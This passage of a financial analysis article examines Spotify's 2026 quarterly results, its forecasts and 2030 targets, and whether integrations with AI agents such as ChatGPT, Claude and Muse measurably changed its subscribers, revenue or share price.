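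None of these people needed an outside assistant. Spotify can promote AI DJ in its own app, to people who are already there to hear music. To use Spotify in ChatGPT, a listener has to know the integration exists, link an account and remember to ask for music there. Popular features in the app could also reduce outside use, because a subscriber who is happy with Prompted Playlist has less reason to ask Claude for a playlist. But the figures do show that millions of people are willing to describe the music they want in words, which is also how they would ask an agent for it.

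### The third quarter and the forecast for the fourth

Rijo takes the third-quarter results from Spotify's shareholder presentation and its filing with the US securities regulator. The forecasts below come from the Reuters report on KSL and from 杨 (2026), *Spotify 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 5.18 亿欧元*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for the fourth quarter |
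|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €4.97 billion | €5.2 billion |
| Gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) | 33.0% | 33.8% |
| Operating income | €672 million | €820 million |
| Monthly active users | 788 million | 818 million |
| Premium subscribers | 306 million | 316 million |

Third-quarter operating income was in line with the €671.8 million analysts had expected. For the fourth quarter, they expected operating income of €813.4 million, 819 million users and 314.7 million subscribers. Spotify's forecast was slightly higher for operating income and subscribers, and slightly lower for users.

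Agents may have contributed to these results, but the revenue figures don't show whether they did, because Spotify divides revenue into Premium and advertising, not by where a listener's request came from. Premium revenue rose 17% from a year earlier, partly because subscriber numbers rose 9%. Exchange rates probably added about two percentage points, and most of the remaining growth probably came from the price rises Houghton mentions. Agents could have helped attract some of the new subscribers, but so could Spotify's improved free tier, its audiobooks, or the concert tickets it has reserved for subscribers since June.

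Advertising revenue grew 9% before currency effects, after growing 3% in each of the two previous quarters. Agents probably don't explain the faster growth either, because much of the change was in how Spotify sold its ads. Revenue from automated ad sales rose by €91 million, while revenue from Spotify's own sales team fell by €53 million.

If the integrations had brought in a lot of new business, growth might have picked up as they arrived.

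| Quarter | Revenue growth from a year earlier, without currency effects | Integration launched |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 13% | ChatGPT, 6 October |
| First quarter of 2026 | 14% | None |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 15% | Claude, 23 April |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 14% | Muse, 23 September |

Growth increased only slightly, and Spotify's January price rise in the United States could explain that by itself. But the table is weak evidence that agents have had no effect, because people take time to start using a new integration and Muse was available for only eight days of the third quarter.

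Spotify's forecast implies that growth in monthly users will slow from 11% in the third quarter to about 9% in the fourth. Norström had already warned that the changes to the free service would cause a slowdown, so the forecast is not clear evidence that agents are keeping people away from the app.

The fourth quarter also includes Wrapped, Spotify's yearly summary of what each user has played. Norström said Wrapped had helped Spotify add more users in the last quarter of 2025 than in any earlier quarter, and that its first day brought in more subscribers than any other day in the company's history. If Spotify gains the 10 million subscribers it expects by the end of December, Wrapped will be a much more obvious explanation than Muse.

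杨 reports that operating expenses rose 26% to €967 million, mainly because of spending on marketing, cloud computing and AI. Investors can see that Spotify is spending more on AI, but not how much extra revenue it produces.

Net income fell from €899 million to €518 million in a year, but the earlier figure included a €202 million tax benefit and a €197 million gain connected with Spotify's debt, neither of which was related to AI agents. Without those two items, the earlier figure would have been close to €500 million.

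### Mixed-up currencies

Spotify reports in euros, but its shares trade in dollars in New York, and some articles mix the two currencies. Houghton compares revenue of $5.58 billion with an estimate of "$4.98 billion" and concludes that Spotify beat expectations by 12%. The estimate was in euros. At the exchange rate Reuters used that day, $5.58 billion is €4.97 billion, so revenue was slightly below the estimate. Cobb uses only euros but rounds revenue up to €5.0 billion, and so reports that Spotify narrowly beat the estimate.

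The same error makes earnings per share look better than they were. Houghton compares $2.79 with an estimate of $2.85, a miss of about 2%. Cobb gives €2.48 against an expected €2.84, a miss of nearly 13%. Anyone who relied on Houghton's figures would think Spotify had excellent revenue and nearly normal earnings that quarter, and might credit AI agents with a jump in sales that did not happen.

### What losing subscribers would cost

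Spotify's third-quarter results allow an estimate of how much it would lose if agents led people to cancel. Advertising revenue was €482 million, or about €1 for each of the 499 million free users. The remaining €4,487 million came from Premium, or about €15 for each of the 306 million subscribers for the quarter, which is just under €5 a month.

If 1% of Spotify's subscribers (about 3.1 million people) left, the company would lose about €45 million in revenue each quarter. That is about 9% of its quarterly advertising revenue.

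The difference is larger for gross profit because, according to 杨, gross margin was 34.5% for Premium and 18.7% for advertising. At those rates, losing the subscribers would reduce gross profit by about €15 million, and losing the advertising would reduce it by about €8 million.

These are simple averages. An American subscriber pays far more than one in India, and people who share a family plan pay less each than individual subscribers, so the revenue lost depends on who leaves. The calculation uses subscriber numbers from the end of the quarter, when there were 6 million more than at the start. It also credits all advertising revenue to free users, although Premium subscribers hear ads in some podcasts. Some people who cancel would keep listening on the free tier, but even if all 3.1 million did, Spotify would recover only about €3 million.

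Losing another 3 million subscribers would have been hard to miss, because it would have halved Spotify's third-quarter gain of 6 million. A smaller loss could easily go unnoticed, because Spotify's own subscriber forecast was off by 1 million.

The same is true of any benefit from agents. If 5% of Muse's first 10 million users bought a Premium subscription they wouldn't otherwise have bought, Spotify would gain 500,000 subscribers and, at the average rate, about €7 million a quarter. That would be a great success for a new integration, but it would add only 0.15% to Spotify's revenue.

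### The targets for 2030

At its May investor day, Spotify set financial targets for 2030 that depend more on what each user pays than on adding users. Axios reports that the company aims for annual revenue growth in the mid-teens, a gross margin of 35% to 40% and an operating margin above 20%. Its operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) was 13.5% in the third quarter. Norström also said Spotify was still on track to reach a billion users by 2030.

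Spotify's revenue in 2025 was about €17 billion. Growth of 15% a year would double that to about €34 billion in 2030. User numbers would have to grow by about 6% a year to reach a billion by the end of 2030, much more slowly than they are growing now. At those rates, Spotify would have to earn considerably more from each user. Its executives told investors they expected to do this through price changes, more clearly separated subscription tiers and paid extras.

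People who can ask an AI agent for music anywhere may find Spotify worth a higher price, but it is harder to sell them an audiobook add-on if they seldom open the app. Spotify's gross margin needs to rise by two percentage points to reach the bottom of its target range, which leaves little room for payments to the companies that run agents. If those companies charged 10% on a fifth of today's Premium revenue, Spotify would pay about €90 million a quarter, and its gross margin would fall by nearly two percentage points.

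### How investors reacted

Spotify's accounts show indirectly that its shares fell in the last three months of 2025. Some of the company's payroll taxes rise and fall with the value of its employees' shares, and Christian Luiga, the chief financial officer, said on a call in February that share price movements had improved quarterly operating income by €67 million compared with the forecast. (Complete Music Update's transcript prints a dollar sign, but Spotify reports in euros.) Söderström said on the same call that there had been "a lot of commentary around AI" for several months. Fear of AI may well have contributed to the fall, but the tax figure can't show how much.

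Spotify's shares rose 13% on its investor day in May. The new margin targets alone gave investors a good reason to buy, since the company had taken nearly two decades to make its first full-year profit.

In August, Spotify's shares fell about 4% before the market opened. Baystreet.ca's *Spotify’s Financial Results Miss Wall Street Expectations* puts the fall at 5%. The company's forecasts for profit and monthly active users were both below estimates (Reuters, *Spotify forecasts profit and monthly active users below estimates, shares fall*, 2026), and user growth was slowing in North America and Europe, two of its major markets (Reuters, *Spotify forecasts weak profit as user growth slows in North America, Europe*, 2026). Reuters describes AI mainly as something Spotify was adding to its service to compete with YouTube, Netflix and the music generators. Investors may have worried that agents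 were behind the slower growth, but the weak forecasts were reason enough for disappointment.

Spotify's shares rose after the October results. KSL reported a gain of nearly 4% before the market opened, while Rijo cites a gain of almost 7%, from $525 to $562, measured at a different time. KSL had updated its report by 7:19 a.m. New York time, probably before Söderström had spoken. Its headline credits the profit forecast to "AI bets", but its examples are AI DJ and playlists made from written prompts, which people use in Spotify's own app. The first investors to buy that morning were probably responding to a profit forecast slightly above expectations, not to anything Söderström said about agents.
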